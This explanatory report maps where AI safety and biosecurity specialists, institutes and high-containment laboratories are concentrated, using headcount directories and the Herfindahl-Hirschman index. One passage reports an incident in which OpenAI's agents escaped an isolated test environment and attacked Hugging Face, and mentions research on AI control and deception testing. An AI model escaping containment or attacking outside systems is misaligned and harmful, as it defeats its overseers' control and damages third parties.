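# Where AI safety and biosecurity expertise and institutions are located, and what their concentration does

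## The two fields and how concentration is measured

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Biosecurity means measures against the deliberate misuse, theft or release of biological agents such as viruses, bacteria and toxins. More broadly, it means protection against catastrophic epidemics of any origin. Both fields depend on fairly few specialists, who work mostly in a few cities in a few countries.

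That clustering may help, since specialists can learn from colleagues nearby. It may also leave many governments without their own experts and allow one event to stop several institutions at once. Weighing these claims requires first specifying what has clustered and how tightly, but neither field has clear boundaries.

### What AI safety covers

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines the field as all research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Some of this research is conceptual, such as classifying harms or debating whether very capable systems would come to pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Other researchers test existing models. They might check whether a language model will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical, or pose as malicious users to see which harmful requests it fulfills, a practice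 called red-teaming. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn how it produces its outputs. Others try to change the systems, for instance by filtering hazardous material out of the training data or working out how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. The field also includes proposals for governing AI.

In practice, many people in AI safety define the field more narrowly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini document a tendency to reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems, which leaves work on bias, privacy and misinformation at the margin of the field or outside it. They think this is a mistake. Because definitions vary, two directories of people in the field can differ widely in size without either containing an error.

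Sources also disagree about where AI safety ends and AI security begins. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to harm that arises without an attacker, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini include research on how well models withstand deliberate attack. A search for "safety" could therefore miss the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and is one of the better-known bodies in the field.

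Several kinds of organisation employ these people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used a list of organisations to collect AI safety papers. The list includes AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta), university centres such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates models, and the UK AI Security Institute. The field also has training programmes and grantmakers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, points newcomers to two mentoring schemes, MATS and SPAR, and lists the UK institute among the funders, so one organisation can fall into two categories. Some government institutes are inside ministries and others are independent, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025).

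### Biosecurity, biosafety and the four levels

Biosafety covers the equipment, training and building design that protect people and the environment from accidental exposure to a biological agent or its accidental release. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a World Bank book chapter by Williams, Lewis and colleagues, reserves "biosecurity" for protection against misuse. It describes a biosafety failure in 2007, when a faulty effluent pipe at a British high-containment laboratory let foot-and-mouth virus into the surroundings and started an epidemic. It also describes a biosecurity failure, the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people. The likely culprit worked at a biodefence laboratory and took the anthrax from there.

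The WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) extends biosecurity beyond microbes to related information, equipment and skills. Laboratory work includes vetting staff, controlling who enters a building, keeping inventories, securing data and regulating the transport of dangerous material. Outside the laboratory, people negotiate treaties, write national rules for risky research and plan for epidemics. Some focus on global catastrophic biological risks, meaning biological events that could do severe and possibly irreversible damage to human civilisation. A team that designs a pandemic response plan works in biosecurity if the term includes work outside the laboratory, but probably doesn't if it covers only laboratory security.

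Governments play a larger role in biosecurity than in AI safety. The contributors and reviewers whom the WHO thanks come from public health agencies, national laboratories (VECTOR in Russia, Sandia in the United States), defence establishments, universities, professional associations and a think tank, and very few come from companies. Because the WHO chose whom to ask, the list indicates the kinds of employer in the field but is not a complete count.

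Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSLs), which the preparedness office of the US health department, ASPR, describes in *Biosafety Levels*. BSL-1 is for agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, and it needs only standard good practice. BSL-2 is for moderate-risk agents that can do harm if inhaled, swallowed or exposed to the skin, and it adds eyewash stations, self-closing lockable doors and access to equipment for decontaminating waste. BSL-3 is for agents that may spread through the air and kill, so staff do all experiments inside ventilated cabinets or sealed enclosures, and air flows from the corridor into the laboratory. BSL-4 is for life-threatening agents with a high risk of airborne infection and no available vaccine or treatment. Staff use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply, and the laboratory is in an isolated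 zone or a separate building.

A biosafety level describes a laboratory's containment and is chosen through a risk assessment of each experiment, which considers the procedure as well as the organism. The level covers only biosafety. A map of BSL-4 laboratories shows where people handle the most dangerous pathogens and know how to do so safely, but those people may not be experts in preventing misuse. The map also doesn't show all the places where there is a risk of misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that most biomedical laboratories are BSL-1 or BSL-2, which are easier to get into.

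### Five things that can cluster

Where a field is located can depend on whether one looks at its funding, the institutions with authority over it, or its people. The WHO's biosecurity guidance is a small example. The US Department of Defense paid for it through its Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the WHO, which is based in Geneva, issued it. The thirteen members of the WHO's biosafety advisory group who are listed as contributors work in thirteen different countries, from Algeria to Trinidad and Tobago.

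The people in these fields are researchers, inspectors, trainers and policy staff. Surveys count them by headcount or in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time. Facilities in biosecurity are mainly laboratories, while in AI safety they are computing power and access to the models being studied. An AI safety institute can lack both. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, for example, proposes a testing institute for the continent and recommends that it work to secure access to advanced computing.

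Publications are the easiest thing to count, but they can mislead about other measures of concentration. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) reports that mainland China produced nearly 36 per cent of the world's papers on AI of every kind, not just safety, in 2025, while the United States remained commercially dominant. Hung suggests that part of the decline in the American share reflects researchers leaving universities for companies, whose work is less likely to reach the database. If so, a country's share of publications can fall even when its researchers stay in the country.

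Money has two addresses, the donor's and the recipient's, and a table of grants may give only one.

Authority is the power to make others act by licensing a laboratory, requiring a test before a product goes on sale, or setting a standard that others follow. It is the hardest of the five to count, partly because it isn't always obvious. The CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the standard American manual on laboratory safety, says it is intended as advice rather than regulation, but acknowledges that some readers use it as regulation.

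A country can have advanced laboratories but little regulatory authority over them. Williams and colleagues count 26 countries that host a BSL-4 laboratory, the most demanding kind. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their defences against biological threats, credited only six of them with regulations for overseeing research on especially dangerous pathogens or other research open to misuse. The index relies on public documents, so a country with unpublished rules would score as if it had none. Even allowing for that, the gap between facilities and authority is wide, since the other twenty countries have no visible rules of this kind.

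### Share, top few, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The simplest measure of concentration is one country's share of the total, such as 40 per cent of researchers. The next simplest is the combined share of the top two, three or five countries. Both are easy to understand, but they ignore how the remainder is spread.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses the whole distribution. Economists devised it for markets. To compute it, square each participant's share and add up the squares:

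HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If a field's people work in four countries, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the total, the squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to an HHI of 0.30. This is the chance that two people picked at random from the field work in the same country, if the first is put back before the second is picked.

Squaring the shares gives large ones much more weight than small ones. The index is 1 if everyone is in one country and close to 0 if the field is spread thinly over very many. With n countries of equal size, each share is 1/n, so the index is n × (1/n)², or 1/n. The reciprocal of the index is therefore an "effective number", the number of equal-sized places that would produce the same score. For the four countries, it is 1/0.30, or about 3.3.

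| Shares (per cent) | Top two | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 70 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 0.40 | 2.5 |

The last two rows have the same top-two share, but the field in the bottom row is far more concentrated in one country. It also includes more countries, so counting countries alone would make it look more widely spread.

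Many sources square percentages instead of fractions, which multiplies the index by 10,000, so 0.30 becomes 3,000. The scale from 0 to 1 is less common in official documents (ProMarket, 2024). On the larger scale, the US Department of Justice considers a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that (*Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*). Those thresholds are meant for merger control and should not be used to compare countries. A field spread evenly over four countries scores 2,500, so any comparison of a handful of countries will come out as "highly concentrated", however evenly the field is spread.

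Researchers apply the index to the geography of science. *Behind Recommender Systems* (2023) used its inverse to track how many countries the authors at a computing conference came from. It also used the Shannon index, borrowed from ecology, which gives small contributors more weight. The four-country example comes to about 3.6 equal-sized places with the Shannon index, instead of 3.3. The gap grows when a distribution includes many places with small shares.

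### What counts as a place

The index depends on the units used to calculate it, and a country-level index misses concentration within countries. If the largest country in the four-country example has all its people in one city, and each of the others spreads its people evenly over five, the HHI across cities is 0.188 and the effective number of cities is about 5. If the largest country's people are instead spread evenly over ten cities, the effective number rises to nearly 23. The country-level index is 0.30 in both cases, although a flood or a lost lease in one city could matter a great deal in the first case and would matter very little in the second.

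Akimitsu (2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence*, provides a real example of the same effect. The index for organisations that produce frontier models (the most capable AI systems) was around 490 in 2025 on the 10,000-point scale, equivalent to about twenty equal-sized developers. Grouping the same models by the developer's nationality gives a much higher index. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000, equivalent to at most two and a half equal-sized countries. Akimitsu reports a higher country figure, 5,539, but it rests on 23 models from the first seven months of 2026 and he treats it as provisional.

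National and local concentration can move in opposite directions. Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 while it fell locally. A national chain has this effect when it opens a branch in a town with one shop.

Blocs of countries raise the same difficulty. If the two smallest countries in the example belong to a union and the analyst counts them as one, the HHI rises from 0.30 to 0.34 even though nobody has moved. Hung's index of AI publications lists the European Union as well as France, Germany and Spain, so it counts those three countries twice.

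The results also depend on whether experts are counted by where they work or by where their parent institution is based. One of the WHO guidance's editors belongs to a University of Oxford research unit in Thailand, and one of its reviewers belongs to the Kenyan office of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A count by parent institution would put them in Britain and the United States. That might be right for a question about who controls a budget, but it would be wrong for a health ministry in Bangkok or Nairobi that wants to know whom it can call.

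Missing data is a bigger problem than any of this, because the result doesn't show that anything is missing. Suppose the compiler of a directory never finds the country that holds 10 per cent. The other three then seem to make up the whole field, the HHI rises to 0.36 and the effective number drops to 2.8. Akimitsu handles small participants that a source does not list individually by keeping them in the total but leaving out their squared shares, which gives a lower bound on concentration. In the example that bound is 0.29, close to the true value. But this method needs a published total, which a directory of organisations usually lacks.

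A place may be missing from a list only because the compiler did not look there, could not read the language, or had no contacts to ask. Databases are also incomplete. Hung's country shares come from the roughly 51 per cent of AI papers for which the database records an author's institution, and the remaining papers may have a different geographic distribution. Lists also change between editions. One version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 45 organisations doing non-technical AI safety work, with 489 FTEs, while another version of the same count lists 49 organisations, with 500 FTEs.

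## Directories and headcounts of AI safety organisations

The usual source for the size of the AI safety field is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which Stephen McAleese posted on two online forums. His first version counted 620 full-time equivalents at 68 active organisations doing technical work, and 489 at 45 doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. That makes about 1,100 people worldwide, up from about 400 in his 2022 estimate. His tables give each organisation's founding year, category and size, but not its location. A map based on them would require adding each location separately, and would have the same gaps as the tables.

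### How McAleese counted

McAleese searched for organisations on the web and with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up the results. Ryan Kidd of the mentoring scheme MATS also shared data with him. McAleese then looked at each organisation's website, team page and LinkedIn, and checked what it had published and who had worked on those publications. He describes his figure for each organisation as "an intuitive guess".

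Large companies' safety staff are the hardest to count this way, because few of their employees work on safety. McAleese estimated the numbers from the companies' research agendas and publications, counting only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but acknowledges that many more people there may work on safety some of the time.

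McAleese's growth graph includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in every year since the company was founded in 2010. In his 2022 model, he had assumed that an organisation starts with one person and grows in a straight line, which would put DeepMind at about 11 in 2015. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought the graph's total for that year, about 50, should have been 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that it was too high. Using a constant figure for DeepMind doesn't affect the 2025 headcount, but it inflates the early totals, so his growth rate of 21 per cent a year for technical staff is probably too low. Another reader thought the 2025 figure for DeepMind was out of date and put the team at more than 40.

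Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, appeared twice in the first version, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A reader noticed, and McAleese replaced both rows with one of 30. The listed total is now 629 FTEs, or 604 without three groups that closed in 2024. (The first version gave a total of 645, although its rows add up to 649.) The correction changes the total only slightly but matters more for ranking organisations, because the two rows together had put Apart Research level with the UK AI Security Institute at the top of the table.

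### Where the technical staff work

The ten largest entries held 297 of the 645 listed FTEs in the first version and hold 287 of the 604 active FTEs in the corrected one, nearly half in both cases. Six of the ten are in the San Francisco Bay Area: Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire in San Francisco, METR, MATS and the shared office Constellation in Berkeley, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. The UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and the evaluator Apollo Research have their main offices in London. Apart Research works largely online and has no obvious home city.

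The next thirteen active entries, all with at least ten FTEs, are more scattered. Five are in the Bay Area (OpenAI, Transluce, FAR.AI, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI) and two are in London (Conjecture and the shared office LISA). The other six are university groups or institutes in places such as Boston, Montreal, Madison and Beijing.

| Main workplace | FTEs, ten largest entries | Share | FTEs, all 23 entries with ten or more | Share |
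|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 158 | 55% | 223 | 51% |
| London | 99 | 34% | 119 | 27% |
| Elsewhere or online | 30 | 10% | 97 | 22% |
| Total | 287 | | 439 | |

London's share drops by seven points when the smaller entries are included, so a ranking of only the biggest organisations would exaggerate how concentrated the field is. The other 43 active entries account for the remaining 165 FTEs. Even if none of those people worked in the Bay Area or London, the Bay Area would have 37 per cent of the technical total and London 20 per cent. The real shares are higher, since the 43 include the Berkeley research groups of Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song. The two minimum shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.175, equivalent to fewer than six equal-sized metropolitan areas.

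Assigning each organisation to a single city is crude. DeepMind has safety researchers in California as well as London, and the British institute has an office in San Francisco. Counting all 30 of DeepMind's FTEs in California instead of London would raise the Bay Area's minimum share to 42 per cent and cut London's to 15, leaving their combined share at 57 per cent.

Non-technical work is distributed differently from technical work. The four largest entries in McAleese's second table are all outside California: the EU AI Office in Brussels (50 FTEs), the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain (40), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, England (25), and the governance staff of the UK AI Security Institute (25). The next largest include Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington (20). People who advise or regulate have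 reason to be near governments, and a single map of "AI safety" hides this difference between technical and non-technical work.

### What the critics change

A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at Berkeley, objected in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that McAleese's count includes only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It therefore misses many academics who do safety research nearly full time without using the label. He also thought the figures for some listed groups were wrong, including CHAI, which McAleese puts at 10 FTEs and he would put at 18.

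Other errors make the field look bigger than it is. A member of the Leverhulme Centre pointed out that its 25 FTEs cover a broad programme in the ethics and governance of AI, of which perhaps a quarter bears on the most advanced systems. On that estimate, about 19 of the 25 should be removed from the count, more than twice the number that the correction to CHAI would add. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess what fraction of each organisation's staff was relevant and may have guessed too high. Most of those 19 would probably still belong in the count under the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend.

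The missing academics probably outweigh both corrections. An automated classification of papers at the main machine-learning conferences linked only about 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 to a known safety organisation or funder. Paper authors aren't FTEs, and many will have written one safety paper among several on other subjects. Still, a list of organisations evidently misses most people who publish on safety at those conferences. Universities are more spread out than AI companies, so including their researchers would probably reduce the Bay Area's share.

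China is the largest known gap. The technical table has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The non-technical table has four, with a total of 35 FTEs. These five entries make up about 4 per cent of all FTEs in the two tables. The CHAI commenter said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names, and suggested looking first at Chinese research institutes.

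China's shortfall is partly real. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that a graduate worried about AI risk has little beyond an underfunded PhD track and a handful of paid positions there. People who would have careers in AI safety in San Francisco, Washington or London tend to pursue it as a hobby. But most of the existing research is in universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), and a search for dedicated organisations is bad at finding university groups. The true Chinese share is therefore very likely above 4 per cent, though the count doesn't show by how much.

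One commenter estimated the total undercount from the way McAleese's figures for past years rose between the 2022 and 2025 versions, which suggested that McAleese kept finding people he had missed. If that pattern continues, the commenter reasoned, the true total is 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current figure. The argument is weakened by the fact that some of the rise comes from a new assumption that organisations have always been their present size. The estimate is still useful for testing how far the undercount could change the geographic shares. If the true technical total is between 906 and 1,208 and all the missing people work outside the Bay Area and London, the minimum combined share of those two places falls from 57 per cent to between 28 and 38 per cent.

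London's second place is less secure than the Bay Area's first. Beijing would match London's 119 FTEs if the count had missed 109 technical researchers in Beijing. That is a lot for a country with so few paid positions, but it is well below the 300 to 600 people this commenter suspects are missing worldwide.

Company staff could push the result the other way. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) roughly estimates how many people work on safety at the leading developers. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, gives her figure as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of them are at OpenAI, where McAleese found 15. Mentat objects that the column never defines safety work and adds OpenAI's 200 to an xAI team of two or three as if they were the same kind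 of thing. Olson and McAleese may differ, for example, on whether to count a team that filters harmful requests to a chatbot. If the 200 is right and all of them work in San Francisco, changing the OpenAI figure alone would raise the Bay Area's minimum share from 37 to 52 per cent.

Changing who counts as safety staff at one company shifts the Bay Area's share by about as much as the commenter's entire undercount would. The Bay Area still leads after most of these corrections, but any precise percentage for its share is doubtful.

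### Attempts to update the count

Directories go out of date quickly. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that two former Google employees have raised $6.5 million for Sampura Research, a nonprofit too recent for the 2025 tables. The tables also omit some older, larger organisations. Safe Superintelligence, which says almost nothing in public about its work, has an estimated 50 employees. Counting all of them would tie it with the UK AI Security Institute as the largest technical entry, although outsiders can't tell how much of their work is safety research.

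In the spring of 2026, MATS commissioned a broader survey of the headcount and annual spending of every AI safety organisation that a contractor could find. The survey relied mostly on public information, and MATS planned to publish the results later that year. The contractor's notes describe several problems that listing more organisations would not solve. People with posts at three or four organisations can be counted at each one, while an organisation's contractors may not be counted at all. Some websites contain only a statement of concern and a contact address, with no sign of later activity. Other organisations work on several risks. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, spends perhaps 10 to 25 per cent of its effort on AI, and counting a fifth of its scholarship programme as part of the AI safety field would not mean very much.

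The headcount of a training programme also depends on the time of year if it includes fellows, because most programmes run in annual or twice-yearly cohorts (Larkin, 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*). McAleese's figure of 20 FTEs for MATS excludes fellows. Including them would give a larger number that varied by month.

Lists also carry over gaps from earlier lists. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* chose its labs and researchers partly from references in previous work and from an earlier survey, so a group that the first compilers missed can be left out of several later lists too. When directories agree on where AI safety work happens, their agreement may therefore not be independent evidence.

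### Government institutes

Governments have spread AI safety work across more countries than private organisations have, although much of it is in or near capital cities. McAleese's tables include the British, American and European bodies and a Chinese association, but omit the institutes of Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and India.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is probably the largest government body that tests advanced models. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. McAleese gives it 75 FTEs across his two tables, so his figure for London is probably low too. Babel, a Ukrainian news site summarising a 2026 Financial Times report, says that several employees had taken sick leave because of stress and that tight deadlines for testing models were affecting staff.

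McAleese estimates that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is much smaller, with 10 FTEs. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose main campus is in Gaithersburg, Maryland, outside Washington. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the centre, then under a different name. In *The Flood*, Leicht calls it "embattled" and describes a draft House bill that would strengthen and fund it.

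The EU AI Office is a department of the European Commission, with staff in Brussels and Luxembourg. It had more than 125 employees in 2025, while McAleese's figure is 50. The lower figure may be better for counting safety staff, because the office also promotes the European AI industry and many of its employees do no safety work. Its headcount is similar to the British institute's, but it has far more authority over companies because, unlike the British and American institutes, it can enforce a law, the EU's AI Act.

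Elsewhere, governments have mostly put their institutes inside existing bodies:

- **Japan** placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government agency in Tokyo.
- **South Korea** opened one in November 2024 within a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. It is in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, and the government planned for about 30 staff.
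- **Singapore** gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which it had set up in 2022 with S$50 million.
- **Canada** announced C$50 million over five years in 2024. The federal industry department in Ottawa runs the institute, and some of the research goes through CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto.
- **India** announced a hub-and-spoke design in 2025, in which a central government programme shares the work among universities and other partners.

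These sums cover different things, so they can be compared only roughly. Canada's C$10 million a year is less than a tenth of the British institute's budget, so readers can infer little about how much testing an institute can do from the fact that it exists. An institute inside a university or research agency can also use its host's staff and computers, which won't appear in the institute's own budget.

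China has taken a looser approach with the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing institutions that represents Chinese experts abroad and advises the government at home. It appears to have official support but isn't a formal government body. The association has no staff of its own and almost no budget, yet McAleese credits it with 10 FTEs. Those people, if they exist, work for its member institutions and may already be counted in other rows, so a headcount is the wrong way to measure a network like this.

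### Evaluators and the companies they test

McAleese's technical table puts three organisations in the category "evals", meaning tests of what AI models can do and how they behave: the UK AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Of these 100 FTEs, 69 are in London and 31 in Berkeley. Other listed groups run evaluations as part of their work, and the AI companies test their own models. The table lists no specialist outside evaluators in China, although Chinese developers released nearly half of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 data.

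METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, is near most of the American companies it assesses. Its 2026 assessment of frontier risks involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. All four have their headquarters in the Bay Area. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The organisation grew out of the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, which is also a Berkeley nonprofit.

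Redwood Research is also in Berkeley. It mainly studies AI control, or how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get round its overseers. In 2026 METR and Redwood investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, METR and Redwood were within a short train ride of one another.

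Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is in the same city as DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. It also evaluates models from American companies, so distance doesn't seem to prevent this work. An evaluator needs access to a model, time to test it before release and sometimes internal records, and a company can grant or refuse these wherever the evaluator is based.

Being near the AI companies probably matters more for hiring. According to Business Standard, Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to recruit enough researchers despite its fundraising. People who can design a hard test for a frontier model could often help build one, and the Bay Area companies that build them hire from the same pool. An evaluation organisation in another city would face less direct competition but have fewer candidates. The count doesn't show which effect is larger.

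METR presents itself as an independent check on companies that have an incentive to build more capable systems. Its location doesn't contradict this, since independence depends mostly on who pays an evaluator and who can stop it from publishing. Shared friends and former employers could plausibly make its staff slower to criticise or give them a better idea of where to look for problems, but a headcount is not evidence of either effect.

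### Shared offices

Some of these organisations share offices. Constellation in Berkeley, which Redwood Research set up, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) rent desks to small organisations, house independent researchers, and host training programmes and events. They can also take in remote employees of organisations based elsewhere. LISA has hosted Apollo Research, ARENA (a course that trains engineers for safety research) and the later stages of MATS.

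Shared offices make headcounts harder to interpret. McAleese gives Constellation 18 FTEs and "LISA and related programs" 10. Those figures can't include everyone who works in the offices, since tenants such as Redwood have their own rows, and if they include some tenants, those people are counted twice. Independent researchers are more likely to be missing than counted twice. The technical table lists only two people under their own names who aren't described as leading a group, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, and there are very likely others.

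The people who run these places also overlap. Kidd is chief executive of MATS in Berkeley, a co-founder and board member of LISA in London, and an adviser or board member at several other organisations in the field. He also supplied data for McAleese's count. His roles make him a good source on the two largest hubs, which he knows unusually well, but a less certain one on what lies outside them. Because of these links, organisations with separate directory entries, names and budgets may depend on the same few people and the same lease.

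## Inventories of biosecurity laboratories and organisations

Published totals for BSL-4 laboratories range from 43 to 110, and one map of BSL-3 work covers 58 countries and territories while another covers 149. The figures differ because the compilers counted different things, sometimes under the same name. High-containment laboratories should still be easier to count than AI safety researchers, because they are buildings with special ventilation and waste treatment, and governments own most BSL-4 laboratories.

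### BSL-4 laboratories

Global BioLabs, a joint project of King's College London and George Mason University in Virginia, keeps the best-known inventory. The *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (King's College London, 2023) lists 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries, up from 59 in 23 countries in 2021. Of the 69, 51 were in operation, three were under construction and 15 were planned. There seems to be no later edition, since *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026), a review published in September 2026, still relies on the 2023 figures.

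The compilers began with earlier lists, then went through each institution's website, searched the literature, wrote to the laboratories and asked an international group of experts to check the result. This method should work fairly well for BSL-4 laboratories. Koblentz (2023), co-director of the project, told the US Congress in *Biosafety and Risky Research* that nearly every BSL-4 laboratory has a website and that their existence is not secret.

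The table compares the 2023 figures with the 2021 regional split, which comes from a summary by the American Council on Science and Health.

| Region | 2021, including planned | 2023, including planned | 2023, operating | Share of operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 25 | 26 | 24 | 47% |
| North America | 14 | 15 | 12 | 24% |
| Asia | 13 | 20 | 9 | 18% |
| Oceania | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8% |
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4% |
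| South America | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 59 | 69 | 51 | |

Asia accounts for seven of the ten additions, but 11 of its 20 laboratories were not yet operating. India alone planned to add four laboratories to its existing two. Counting laboratories that were not yet operating cuts Europe's share from 47 to 38 per cent. The total therefore makes BSL-4 work look more widely spread than it was in 2023, although it may be accurate for the 2030s if governments build what they have announced.

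Some of this has changed since the Global BioLabs count, which listed only one BSL-4 laboratory in South America, planned for Brazil. RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) includes a September 2023 photograph of a laboratory in Buenos Aires, captioned as Latin America's first at level 4. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in February 2026 that 19 countries and Taiwan had BSL-4 laboratories and that four more countries were planning or building them. Its total of 24 places is three fewer than the Global BioLabs count. A few plans may have lapsed, or the GAO may have used stricter criteria.

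Of the 62 BSL-4 laboratories with a known location, 46, or about three quarters, are or will be in urban areas. The summary of the 2023 report applies this share to operating laboratories, but only 51 laboratories were operating, so at least 11 of the 62 were not. "Urban" here means that more than 50,000 people live within 2.5 miles, which is useful for judging how many people an accidental release might reach. The figure doesn't show whether several laboratories share a city, which a hub in the sense used for AI safety would require.

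A count of laboratories also gives equal weight to facilities that differ greatly in size and capability. Of the 46 with known floor space, 22 are smaller than 200 square metres and only nine are larger than 1,000. Only 15 can work with infected animals under BSL-4 conditions, so a government that needed to test an Ebola vaccine in animals would have far fewer laboratories to choose from than the 69 on the list. Eight of the 15 are in the United States, and Canada and China have two each. North America therefore has two thirds of the laboratories that can do animal work, but only 22 per cent of all BSL-4 laboratories on the list.

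Government public health bodies own 41 of the 66 laboratories with known owners. Thirteen are primarily defence laboratories, ten belong to universities and two are private.

### Where "over 100" comes from

In 2025, Muluneh, Moa and colleagues published a much higher BSL-4 total in *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 (BSL-3) and BSL-4 Laboratories for Public Health Threats Reduction*, in the *Journal of Public Health*. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, the totals were 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries and 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries.

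Bloggers picked up the first number. *Over 100 ‘BSL-4’ Bioweapons Labs Now Operate Worldwide, with More Under Construction* (2025) has the total roughly right, but the ownership data above do not support the word "bioweapons". It is also doubtful that all 110 labs were operating.

King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023), the press release for the Global BioLabs report, put the number of laboratories handling dangerous pathogens at more than 100. That figure combines 51 operating BSL-4 laboratories with 55 operating "BSL-3+" laboratories, for a total of 106. BSL-3+ laboratories are BSL-3 facilities that take extra precautions for especially risky experiments, often with bird flu. No international standard defines those precautions, so the report relied on laboratories' own descriptions. It identified 57 BSL-3+ laboratories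 in 28 countries, including two not yet operating.

The gap between 69 and 110 is harder to explain. Garbuglia and colleagues place 46 per cent of the 110, or about 51 laboratories, in the WHO's European Region, nearly twice the 26 that Global BioLabs lists for Europe. The WHO's region also extends into Central Asia, but Global BioLabs lists only one laboratory there, planned for Kazakhstan. Most of the 41 extra laboratories are therefore in Europe.

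Britain may account for several of the extra laboratories in Muluneh's count. Global Research's *Study Finds 3,625 High-Containment Biolabs Worldwide* (2026) summarises Muluneh's results and attributes 13 BSL-4 laboratories to the United Kingdom and 17 to the United States. The article campaigns for a worldwide moratorium on experiments that give pathogens new abilities, so its country figures should be treated with some caution, though its totals match those in the review. Global BioLabs lists only 15 laboratories in all of North America, including Canada. The project seems unlikely to have overlooked many maximum-containment buildings in two of the most open countries on its list. Muluneh and colleagues may have counted separate sealed suites on one site as separate laboratories, or included some that had closed.

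Earlier counts of American BSL-4 laboratories also disagreed. Garbuglia and colleagues list three totals from 2007 and 2008: 12 according to the Federation of American Scientists, 11 according to Gronvall and colleagues, and five according to federal auditors. They find the discrepancy worrying because the government ought to know who holds the most dangerous pathogens. But most of the apparent disagreement was about whether to count unfinished laboratories. The first total included three under construction and two of unconfirmed status, and the second included four under construction. Without those, both totals fall to seven.

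The review describes the 69 laboratories in the Global BioLabs report as operating or under construction, although 15 of them were only planned. It also gives a WHO figure of 43 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide and mentions one in Kyrgyzstan, built with Canadian support, although Kyrgyzstan isn't among the 27 countries in the Global BioLabs count.

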